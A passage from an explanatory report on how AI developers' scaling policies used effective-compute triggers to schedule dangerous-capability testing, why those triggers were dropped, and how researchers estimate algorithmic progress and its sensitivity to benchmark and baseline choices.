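The same revision removed the sixfold buffer. Anthropic explained that the science of testing was not mature enough to predict precisely how large the buffer should be, though it still hoped to set one eventually. Instead, it would informally estimate how further training would affect a model's results. If a model was barely below a danger level, the company could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold rise. These precautions were sensible, and Anthropic was honest to drop a figure it couldn't support, but without a stated buffer,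 no one could work out how large an error in effective compute the policy could tolerate. Anthropic also aimed to finish each full assessment within about a month of the trigger. At 15-fold growth a year, effective compute rises by about a quarter in a month, so the real interval would be closer to fivefold than fourfold.

Critics also noticed that Anthropic had promised to carry out the preliminary assessment "routinely", without specifying how often. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post about the revision, objected that this was weaker than the original commitment and that a full assessment at least every six months would have been better. In the comments, a member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team replied that the policy already required this. Another commenter noted that the new wording seemed to set when testing had to start, while the old wording had implied a deadline for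 finishing it. The objector conceded that Anthropic surely meant six months at most, and was mostly annoyed that looser wording made it harder to say exactly what the company had promised. The complaint is fair, since outsiders can hold a company only to what it wrote.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, reported that the model did not meet either standard for being "notably more capable" than Claude Opus 4, so the policy did not require a full assessment. Anthropic still ran some of the tests.

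### The rule for pausing at 1x

The 2025 version also used effective compute to decide when to pause training. If a model turned out to need ASL-3 security that Anthropic could not provide immediately, the company would not train any other model with 1x or more of that model's effective compute. It would monitor each new model during pre-training and, if one reached that level, pause training until the security was in place.

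This rule is easier to apply than the fourfold trigger in one respect, because the developer already has the dangerous model and can compare the new one to it directly instead of guessing how far away the danger is. But the rule has no margin for error. If Anthropic's estimate were too low by a factor of 1.5, the new model would have 1.5 times the effective compute of the dangerous one before training stopped. A developer that wanted a margin could stop at half the dangerous model's effective compute, but it would probably be pausing sooner than it needed to.

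The 1x rule also depends heavily on what the comparison measures. Suppose the first model needed stronger security because it was unusually good at biology. A new model could be equally good at biology but much worse at coding, and a weighted average of the two would put it below 1x. The rule would then let training continue even after the new model had become as dangerous as the old one.

### How the triggers disappeared

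All three companies have since moved away from fixed multiples. OpenAI's April 2025 framework instead lists the kinds of system it covers, including every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, any AI agent that substantially advances what such systems can do, and smaller updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework commits the company to evaluating its most powerful models regularly, and to evaluating any others that may represent an exceptional increase in capability.

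Anthropic kept its fourfold trigger until February 2026, when it replaced the policy with version 3.0. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all its public models and some that it uses only internally, and explains the risks they pose and why the company thinks it reasonable to go ahead. If Anthropic releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than those in the latest report, it must also publish an analysis of how that model changes the risks.

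In version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic compares the new model with every model whose risks it has already analysed in public, in a Risk Report or elsewhere. If Anthropic determines that a model used only inside the company could pose significantly greater risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research, it has 30 days from then to publish an analysis. It does not attach a number to "significantly" in either case.

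Anthropic has not publicly explained why it dropped the fourfold trigger. The changelog gives detailed reasons for the 2024 changes, but it describes version 3.0 only as a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to the announcement. The announcement (Anthropic, 2026) discusses the difficulty of knowing whether a model has crossed a danger level, the lack of government action, and the impossibility of meeting the strictest security standards alone, but it doesn't mention the trigger or effective compute. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund), the Centre for the Governance of AI's otherwise detailed account of the changes, doesn't mention them either.

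The most likely explanation is that the trigger had lost much of its purpose. Anthropic had introduced it to avoid training a model past the point where the policy required a pause. Version 3.0 removed the general promise to pause, although the company would still delay development in some circumstances, such as when it had a significant lead over its competitors. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, calls this the biggest change in the new version. He argues that rigid commitments can force a company to put effort into the wrong things and lead its staff to follow the letter of a rule rather than its spirit. He does not apply this argument to the fourfold trigger, but it fits Anthropic's complaint that the three-month deadline had made its tests worse.

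The tests had also become less informative. By 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But passing didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A trigger determines when to run a test, so it is of little use if the test can't show whether the risk is high or low.

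Even so, Anthropic gave up a useful deadline that made it possible to tell when tests were late. In 2024, it had to admit that it had run its tests three days late. No one could make a similar finding about "significantly more capable", since Anthropic decides what counts. The new clauses also apply only to models that the company has released or is already using, whereas the old trigger applied during training as well. Anthropic can still test models during training, and presumably does, but its policy no longer requires it to do so at any set point.

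In return, Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report at least every six months, even if none of its models has improved much. Under the older policy, it could decide that a model was not notably more capable and take no further steps. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, it rises about 3.9 times in six months, so the longest gap between reports is close to the old fourfold interval. But the six-month limit does not shorten when progress speeds up. At 81-fold growth a year, effective compute would rise ninefold in six months, and whether the public heard anything sooner would depend on Anthropic's own judgement of which models were significantly more capable or more dangerous.

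## How effective compute is estimated

A company that tests its models after every fourfold rise in effective compute needs a way to measure that rise. Researchers have five main methods. Two involve training comparison models, which mostly only developers can do at a useful scale. The other three use published results to estimate how quickly training methods are improving across the field. Recent estimates of that rate range from about threefold to 60-fold a year.

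### The compute needed to reach a fixed target

The oldest method is to pick a level of performance and track how much compute it takes to reach it as the years go by. Hernandez and Brown chose the accuracy of AlexNet, which was 79.1% on a set of labelled photographs called ImageNet. (An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the network's top five guesses.) They retrained later image-recognition networks, mostly from public code, and worked out how much compute each one had used by the time it matched AlexNet:

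compute to reach the target = FLOP per image × images per pass × passes needed

A pass, or epoch, is one run through all the training images. EfficientNet-b0, released in 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half as many FLOP per pass, so it needed 44 times less compute. Efficiency therefore doubled every 16 months, or grew about 1.7-fold a year. The factor of 25 in the estimate of effective compute covers only the years to 2018.

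This method requires no theory of how performance depends on compute, and anyone with the code and enough chips can repeat it. But small choices about training can change the result substantially. The AlexNet run lasted 90 passes through the training data, although the network had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62. Stopping there would have reduced the measured gain from 44-fold to 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also lowered the learning rate smoothly in the newer networks instead of in sudden steps. This barely changed their final accuracy, but it often made them look two to four times as efficient at reaching AlexNet's level.

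The result also depends on the performance target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that an easy target makes better methods look unimportant, because an old model can reach it with a little more compute. If the target is very hard, the old model might need an almost unlimited amount of compute, so better methods seem to explain nearly all the progress. Hernandez and Brown found a similar rate for a harder ImageNet target, with efficiency doubling every 17 months, but in machine translation it doubled about every six months.

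### Fitting one equation to many published models

A fixed target wastes most of the available data, since only the few models that set a new record for efficiency affect the result. *Algorithmic progress in language models* instead fits a single equation to about 231 models from 2012 to 2023. For each model, the researchers needed its publication date, its number of parameters, the size of its training dataset and its loss on one of three standard collections of text. They started with the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues:

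L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the total loss, E is the irreducible loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The researchers replaced N and D with the effective parameters and effective data described earlier, which they assumed grow exponentially:

effective N = N × e^(g·t)  and  effective D = D × e^(h·t)

where t is the number of years since a reference date. Fitting the equation to the data gives g and h. Better methods then double effective compute every ln 2 ÷ (g + h) years.

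The researchers' preferred equation gives a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. (The 8.8 months quoted earlier comes from another version.) An 8.4-month doubling time means methods became about 2.7 times as efficient each year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. These intervals assume the preferred equation is correct, but the researchers tried about 90 versions, and several predicted the data almost equally well. Pooling the ten best gives a similar doubling time of 7.8 months but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months, or a 1.6-fold to 256-fold gain each year.

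The estimate is uncertain partly because developers adopted better methods and increased compute at the same time. If nearly every model from 2021 has both more compute and better methods than nearly every model from 2017, it is hard to tell from the data how much each contributed. The fitted rate also implies that methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2014 and 2023, but the researchers found no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data.

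The equation also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review by one of the study's lead authors, admits that this is clearly false. It cites a critic's argument that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower, and calls the argument a potentially devastating rebuttal.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, relax this assumption. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark of knowledge and reasoning. They fitted this equation:

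log-odds of the score = constant + slope × log(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds of a score is the logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. It is useful here because, unlike a percentage, it has no upper limit. A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 0.79. Between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024, the log-odds rose by about 0.69 for models from the same developer with the same compute, enough to raise a score from 30% to 46%. Dividing 0.69 by 0.79 gives 0.875, and 10^0.875 is 7.5, so better methods improved scores as much as using 7.5 times the compute would have. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so this gain is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 3.5 each year.

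The other terms in the equation show that a field-wide rate can be very inaccurate for a particular model. Some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. Even among models from the same developer, after adjusting for release date, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. A company that multiplied its raw FLOP by the average rate of progress could therefore get an estimate far too inaccurate to use with any of the triggers in the company policies.

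### Removing improvements one at a time

A more direct approach is to run ablation studies, in which researchers train one model with a particular improvement and another without it, then compare how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. They repeat this for each improvement and multiply the gains together.

Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with an LSTM, the type of network it replaced. At the loss a transformer reaches with 10^15 FLOP, the improvements they tested were together equivalent to using 7.9 times as much compute. Some of these improvements give larger gains in larger models. According to Epoch AI, extrapolating the scaling curves to 10^23 FLOP gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold, or 2.23-fold a year.

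The study also indicates where the gains came from, which the statistical methods cannot do reliably. At 2023 compute levels, the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If the total gain were 20,000-fold, the switch would contribute a factor of about 1,250, leaving a factor of 16 for everything else. Most of the rest came from dividing compute better between model size and training text, as Chinchilla did. This suggests that progress comes in occasional large jumps, which a smooth annual rate describes poorly.

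However, the experiments were very small, using at most about 10^18 FLOP, so the larger figure depends on extrapolating the curves across five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also left out post-training, and used a figure from earlier research for the effect of better data instead of measuring it.

Efficiency gains don't reliably multiply, as two image-recognition techniques show. Batch normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a stable range, cut the compute needed to reach one accuracy target 14-fold. GoogLeNet, whose designers mainly credited its sparser connections, needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy. Multiplying the two suggests a gain of about 60-fold, but ShuffleNet, which used both ideas, was only 25 times as efficient as AlexNet. The comparison is rough because the two gains were measured at different levels of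 accuracy, but the product is clearly too high.

Removing an improvement can also break the model. When Hernandez and Brown took batch normalisation out of ShuffleNet, they couldn't get the network to learn. Taken literally, this result means the technique's gain is infinite, but they suspected that the network would have trained if they had chosen its starting values more carefully. A developer can avoid some of these problems by training one model with all the improvements and one with none. Comparing the two gives the total gain directly, so separate ablations are needed only to explain it.

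### Reading a new model off a developer's own curve

A developer can estimate a model's effective compute using the reference curve described earlier. It trains a series of reference models, each with perhaps ten times the compute of the one before, and compares their loss with the new model's on text that none of the models saw in training.

This is the only one of the five methods that directly gives the figure needed to check a company's trigger. It also takes fairly little compute. Training four models with 10^21, 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP would use about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP in total, roughly 1% of the compute for a 10^26 FLOP model.

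If a ladder includes only small models to save compute, new models perform far better than its largest member, and a small error in the fitted slope can produce a large error in their effective compute. Suppose the largest model on the ladder used 10^24 FLOP and has a reducible loss of 0.60, while the new model's is 0.42. If the fitted slope b is 0.10, the new model's effective compute is 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If b is 0.09, it is 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP, about 50% more. Part of this error cancels out when the developer compares two models on the same curve. If the last tested model had a reducible loss of 0.50, the two slopes give increases of 5.7-fold and 6.9-fold, and either would set off a fourfold trigger.

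The developer must also train the reference models well. If it spends months tuning its new model but only a day tuning the reference models, the reference recipe will look worse than it is, and every new model will seem to have more effective compute than it does. This error also partly cancels in comparisons between new models, as long as the reference models are equally badly tuned at every size.

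Outsiders can estimate effective compute only roughly, because companies generally don't publish how they trained their best models or how much compute they used. Epoch AI made one such estimate using gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025. The model used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores much better on MMLU. Epoch AI looked at how MMLU scores rose with compute among OpenAI's other models to estimate how much more compute the older methods would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b's score. The result implies that compute efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year.

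### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Benchmarks are harder to use than loss, because models soon get nearly everything right. A test that separates the models of 2020 is useless for those of 2025, and the reverse is also true. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, deal with this by linking 38 benchmarks through the models that took more than one of them. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models and fitted this equation:

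score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Each model has one capability number, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%, and the score is 50% when a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 would score about 23% and GPT-5 about 88%.

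Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it updates as new scores come in. Its scale is different, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI research. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that combining so many benchmarks makes the result harder to interpret, because a point on the index doesn't correspond to anything outside it. But the capability numbers seem to measure something real. Ho and colleagues found that they match the length of the software tasks that models can complete (an R² of 0.85) more closely than most single benchmarks do.

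To get from capability to effective compute, they assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the training method. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share a recipe and differ mainly in size. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

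This estimate is very sensitive to k. Two of the Llama families give rates of fourfold and fivefold a year. The third, Llama 3.1, has a lower k and gives 20-fold, because if compute contributes less to capability, better methods must have contributed more. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain the difference and were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result, but had no strong reason to exclude it. Uncertainty within each family widens the range to between 1-fold and 50-fold a year. Using only the models with the best training methods at each date, instead of the most capable ones, raises the central estimate to ninefold.

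Some evidence supports the middle of this range. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 a year, and better methods explain roughly 0.30 of that. For compute to explain the other 0.25, it would have to grow about 4.4-fold a year, which is close to the actual growth in compute used for the largest training runs.

A single capability number also doesn't show what a model is good at. Claude models do better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicts, and worse on one that involves images. The choice of benchmarks therefore affects which developer seems to have the best methods, and so do arbitrary decisions about how to count them. For example, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in the equation without changing any questions or answers.

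### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) distinguishes catch-up progress from progress at the frontier. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to do something that an earlier model could already do. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the most advanced models for a given amount of compute. Catch-up progress is much easier to measure, because both the old model and the newer one that matches it with less compute exist. Measuring frontier progress requires estimating how much compute a model built with an old method would have needed to match the newest model, because nobody has trained such a model.

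Scher's analysis measures only catch-up, by applying the fixed-target method to many targets. He took capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a dozen score levels, he listed the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to estimate how fast the required compute was falling. The median rate across the levels is 16-fold a year. An average that gives more weight to the levels he considered more reliable is 57-fold, which he rounds to 60. After considering other research, his best guess is 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

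One pair of models shows that rates like these are possible. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute and did better on benchmarks. At that pace, training efficiency would improve about 40-fold in a year. But the newer model reasons at length before answering, so running it can take more compute than running the older one.

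Some individual results are implausibly large. At one score level, the estimated compute requirement falls 30,000-fold a year. That trend starts with Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less, and *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* acknowledges that methods didn't improve that much in a week. Epoch AI found a more extreme case, in which GPT-5 appeared a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. That implies a gain of 244 million-fold a year.

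Mistakes in the data cause a similar problem. The method always picks the model with the lowest compute, so it tends to pick models with underestimated compute. An early version of the analysis gave a rate of 200-fold a year because of a few entries that Scher now thinks were wrong.

A critic objected that the results depended on two inefficient models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Scher removed both and got an average of 44-fold, while the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic withdrew that objection but still thought the method overestimated progress, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks. They agreed that threefold a year was too low for catch-up. The median seems the better summary of this evidence, since one or two unusual models have little effect on it.

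Catch-up is likely to be fast because, once a capable model exists, other developers can train smaller models on its outputs and know that the goal is achievable. Mertens and colleagues found a large gap between catch-up and frontier progress in their data. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro (after adjusting for guessing) fell 50-fold. At the frontier, compute grew nearly 5,000-fold and explained 80–90% of the best models' performance. But catch-up isn't necessarily faster. If adding compute to the largest models brings smaller and smaller improvements, a better method could improve frontier models as much as a very large increase in compute would.

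A company deciding when to test its next model needs the frontier rate, while a government that wants to know who else could soon build such a model needs the catch-up rate. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), which considers whether governments could still halt AI development, estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year. If a dangerous model takes 10^25 FLOP today, an equally capable one would take 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP in a year at the low end and 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP at the high end.

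### Comparing the estimates

| Source | Method | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Fixed target | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | Not given |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Ablation | Pre-training, extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP | 2.2× | Not given |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Statistical fit | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
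| Mertens and colleagues | Statistical fit | MMLU-Pro, 2022–2025 | 3.5× | Not given |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined benchmarks | Most capable models | 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI | Many fixed targets | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16× or 60× | 2–200× (around a best guess of 20×) |

The lower estimates mostly cover pre-training alone or older models, and the highest covers catch-up. Epoch AI also reports a wider interval for *Algorithmic progress in language models*, 1.5-fold to 64-fold, based on updated data. With that interval, the ranges given for language models all overlap, so those estimates don't strictly contradict each other.

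Some of the agreement between estimates is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimates measure different quantities. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, lists three estimates of about three- to fourfold a year. One is the pre-training estimate of 2.7-fold, and another is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The third, from a different paper by Gundlach and colleagues, measures how fast the cost of running models has fallen, not the cost of training them.

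The 2026 review from Epoch AI gives a best guess that algorithmic progress, including post-training, raises efficiency tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Its author admits that the estimate may be somewhat arbitrary. He is also suspicious of the figure because it implies that methods became about a million times as efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, though the two models' designs aren't very different. Better training data probably explains much of the gain, in which case "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for it. The name hardly matters for effective compute, because a model needs testing just as much whether better data or a better algorithm improved it.

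Other publications use different figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still takes its rate of algorithmic progress from a 2024 study. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites sixfold annual progress in algorithms but assumes that effective compute grows only tenfold a year, which it calls conservative. That is well below the 30-fold growth implied by combining its sixfold figure with the safety report's estimate that training compute grows about fivefold a year.

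The disagreement has a limited effect on how often a testing trigger fires. If training compute grows fivefold and methods improve tenfold each year, effective compute grows 50-fold a year, and a trigger set at a fourfold increase fires about every four months. It would fire about every seven months at the low end of Epoch AI's interval and about every three months at the high end.

The rate of efficiency gains matters much more for forecasts of whether AI research could accelerate itself. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) simulates AI systems doing a growing share of AI research while the numbers of chips and human researchers stay fixed. Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of all the simulations, in 85% of the fifth with the fastest efficiency gains, and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

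## How the choice of benchmark and baseline changes the result

A model has no single effective-compute value, even if its developer knows exactly how it trained the model. The value depends on which tests the developer uses, how it combines the results, which older training recipe supplies the reference curve, and how large the compared models are. Any of these choices, or a modest error in measuring the loss, can put the model above or below a fourfold trigger.

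### Why small errors grow

A small percentage error in the reducible loss becomes a percentage error about 1/b times as large in effective compute. With b at 0.097, as in the worked example, a developer that measures the reducible loss 2% too low overstates effective compute by about 23%.

An error in loss distorts the compute estimate more when the curve is flatter, because a small difference in loss then corresponds to a large difference in compute. Gundlach and colleagues measured a slope of 0.067 for LSTMs, the older type of network. At that slope, the same 2% error inflates the estimate by 35%, compared with 14% at the slope of 0.154 implied by Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments.

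The reducible loss also depends on the irreducible loss, which researchers can only estimate. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it at 1.69, and a later analysis of their data gave 1.8. In the worked example, total loss fell from 2.10 to 2.02, which implied a sixfold rise in effective compute assuming an irreducible loss of 1.60. With the same slope, the rise would be 4.4-fold if the irreducible loss were 1.50 and tenfold if it were 1.70. A developer that revised its estimate would also refit the slope, which would cancel part of the difference. But errors in the estimate matter more as models improve, because their total loss gets closer to the irreducible loss.

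Benchmarks have a similar problem when they saturate, meaning that models get nearly everything right. Mertens and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds of a score on MMLU-Pro by 0.79. On a benchmark with that slope, overstating a score by one percentage point would have these effects:

| True score | Measured score | Effective compute overstated by a factor of |
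|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 1.1 |
| 90% | 91% | 1.4 |
| 95% | 96% | 2.0 |
| 98% | 99% | 7.8 |

At the top of the scale, a gain of one percentage point is enough to set off a trigger set at a fourfold increase in effective compute. On a 500-question test, five lucky answers would produce that gain. Saturation can also hide real progress, because two models that both score 98% may differ greatly on harder problems that the benchmark doesn't include.

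### Combining several tests

Suppose a developer compares a new model with the last one it fully tested. Judging by the new model's loss, effective compute has risen 2.5-fold on general text and sevenfold on code. Both measurements can be accurate, since the developer may have improved its code data more than its other data. Whether the model reaches a fourfold threshold then depends on how much weight the code result gets.

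In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic planned to use a weighted combination of datasets relevant to its danger levels, such as coding and science, but didn't specify the weights. It called the method an open research question and said it might later replace effective compute with a similar metric.

The result depends on the averaging method as well as the weights. The developer could average the two multiples directly, average them on a logarithmic scale, or average the losses and then convert the result to compute. The last column below assumes a slope of 0.097 for both kinds of text and a reducible loss half as large on code as on general text.

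| Weight on code | Average of the multiples | Average on a log scale | Average of the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.9× | 3.4× | 3.0× |
| 40% | 4.3× | 3.8× | 3.2× |
| 50% | 4.8× | 4.2× | 3.5× |
| 60% | 5.2× | 4.6× | 3.8× |
| 70% | 5.7× | 5.1× | 4.3× |

The trigger fires once code has a weight of about 33%, 46% or 64%, depending on the method. Averaging the losses gives the lowest effective compute figures and so needs the 64% weight, because code losses are smaller numbers and code therefore counts for less than its stated weight. A developer that averaged the losses with an even split between code and general text could believe it had treated them equally, yet miss a rise that would have fired the trigger under the other two methods.

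The logarithmic average is probably the most natural of the three, since effective compute grows by multiplication. But any average can hide a large improvement in one area. If the worry is that a model could help with cyberattacks, a sevenfold improvement in code is a good reason to test it, however little its prose has improved. A safer rule would be to run the full tests when any risk-relevant area reaches a fourfold improvement. This would cause more false alarms, but they would do little harm.

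### The case of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic faced this problem in June 2024, when it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* reports that the model solved 64% of the problems in an internal coding test, compared with 38% for Claude 3 Opus, the company's previous best model. Each problem consisted of an open-source codebase and a description of a bug to fix or a feature to add. The model could run code and correct its mistakes, and it succeeded only if its final version passed tests it couldn't see. Anthropic nevertheless judged that the new model was below the fourfold trigger.

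The model's gains on other tests were much smaller. The addendum also gives scores for Claude 3 Sonnet, a weaker model from the same family as Opus, and the gap between those two models can serve as a rough ruler. Suppose that Opus had five times the effective compute of Claude 3 Sonnet, and that the log-odds of each score rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. Each test then implies a different rise from Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

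| Test | Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Implied rise from Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 78.3% | 86.8% | 88.7% | 1.6× |
| MATH (mathematical problems) | 43.1% | 60.1% | 71.1% | 3.2× |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 92.3% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 3.3× |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 40.4% | 50.4% | 59.4% | 4.3× |
| HumanEval (short Python tasks) | 73.0% | 84.9% | 92.0% | 4.8× |
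| Internal coding test | 21% | 38% | 64% | 7.8× |

The fivefold gap is an assumption. If it were threefold, only the internal coding test would reach the trigger, and if it were tenfold, every test except MMLU would. But the spread between the tests doesn't come from that assumption, and is wide enough that Anthropic could have defended either answer about whether the trigger had been reached.

In *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a LessWrong discussion of the release, one commenter suggested that the fourfold trigger might be too large. They thought the coding test was unusually realistic and relevant to whether a model could act autonomously, so a nearly doubled score should probably have required a full round of tests. To check the metric itself, they proposed that Anthropic predict each model's results on dangerous-capability tests and reconsider the trigger if a model did at least 10% better than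 predicted. This seems a good proposal because it would work even if nobody knew which measure of effective compute was correct.

Another commenter thought the problem lay in how Anthropic divided its compute between model size and training data. Developers often train a small model on far more text than is optimal, because small models are cheaper to run. Suppose an optimally trained model has N parameters and sees 20N tokens, which takes 120N² FLOP. A model a third of the size, trained on 180N tokens, takes 360N² FLOP and performs about equally well, by the commenter's estimate. An optimally trained model with 3N parameters and 60N tokens then takes 1,080N² FLOP. Compute triples at each step, but performance improves only at the second, by as much as it would from a ninefold increase in compute between optimally trained models.

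A reply pointed out that this describes raw compute, and that two equally good models should have the same effective compute. The commenter answered that developers might be calculating effective compute by multiplying raw FLOP by the gain from each new method, in which case the problem would remain. This is the difference between the output and input readings described earlier. Even on the input reading, Anthropic's trigger was based on the increase since the last fully tested model. The largest model has nine times the compute of the first, so it would avoid testing only if the small, heavily trained model had been fully tested.

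Anthropic's decision also has a reasonable defence. The internal test gave no credit for partial success, so a modest gain in reliability could raise the score a lot. On a problem with 20 steps that must all be right, raising the model's reliability from 95.3% to 97.8% per step raises its success rate from 38% to 64%. Anthropic also voluntarily tested the model for risks involving biological and other weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. The UK's AI Safety Institute tested a nearly finished version, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, did an initial study of the model's autonomous abilities. The model stayed below all of Anthropic's warning levels. Anthropic considered the model's gains in risk-related areas consistent with the incremental training and elicitation techniques it had used.

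If much of the coding gain came from fine-tuning, pre-training loss would not have reflected it. That may explain the low figure but doesn't fully justify it, because the 2023 policy, which was then still in force, counted fine-tuning improvements as part of effective compute. The tests suggest that Anthropic was right about the model's danger level. They are weaker evidence that the trigger was well designed, because the trigger hadn't required them.

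### Older and newer baselines

An older baseline gives a model a larger multiplier, because more years of improvements count towards it. Suppose training methods become three times as efficient each year, and a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The model's effective compute is 3 × 10^25 FLOP measured against 2025 methods, and 8.1 × 10^26 FLOP measured against 2022 methods. A developer that moved its baseline from 2022 to 2025 would cut the reported figure by a factor of 27 without changing the model. A rule that applied above 10^26 FLOP of effective compute would therefore need to specify the baseline.

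Comparing two models on the same curve removes most of this difference, but the slope of the curve still matters. A 10% fall in reducible loss counts as a 3.1-fold rise in effective compute on the curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to modern transformers, and as a 4.8-fold rise on their LSTM curve. The same improvement would therefore set off a fourfold trigger only with the LSTM baseline.

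Switching baselines partway through makes a record of effective compute hard to interpret. Two successive 10% falls in loss amount to a 23-fold rise in effective compute on the LSTM curve. If a developer used that curve for the first fall and the transformer curve for the second, it would report a 15-fold rise. It could correct the older figure later only if it had kept the original loss measurements.

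Developers are unlikely to use an LSTM as a baseline today, and the choice among transformers seems to matter much less. Gundlach and colleagues also trained a "retro" transformer, with several components reverted to older designs, and measured its slope at 0.089. On that curve, a 10% fall in reducible loss corresponds to a 3.3-fold rise in effective compute, close to the 3.1-fold rise for the modern transformer. A baseline a few years old is therefore probably good enough for comparing successive models, unless an advance as important as the transformer has appeared since.

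The baseline also has to be well tuned. Gundlach and colleagues first considered training their LSTMs with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting. Older studies had recommended dropout, but for much smaller datasets. When they turned it off, the loss of one LSTM fell from 6.5 to 5.9. On their LSTM curve, with an irreducible loss of 1.9, getting the same improvement from scaling alone would take about eight times the compute. If they had kept dropout on at every model size, the compute advantage of transformers over LSTMs would have seemed about eight times larger.

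### Improvements that depend on scale

A single algorithmic multiplier makes sense only if an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption, starting with ablations on a transformer of 3.6 million parameters. Most of the gains were small:

- Changing the activation function, which transforms the numbers passing between layers, saved a factor of 1.17.
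- A newer way of encoding the position of each word saved a factor of 1.44.
- Moving the normalisation step saved a factor of 1.87.
- Changing how the learning rate falls during training saved less than 5%.

Together, the changes from the retro transformer to the modern one should have reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5, but the measured factor was only 1.33. The researchers suspect that an old component performs worse in a modern network than with the parts it was designed for, which would make each replacement look more valuable than it was.

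They then trained models of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters, to see whether the savings changed with scale. As compute rose, the modern and retro transformers improved at nearly the same rate, but transformers improved faster than LSTMs. A transformer needed six to eight times less compute than an LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 26 times less to reach a lower loss of 4.4.

A multiplier grows like this whenever a new method has a steeper curve. If the old recipe has slope b_old and the new one has slope b_new, then

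algorithmic multiplier ∝ C^(b_new/b_old − 1)

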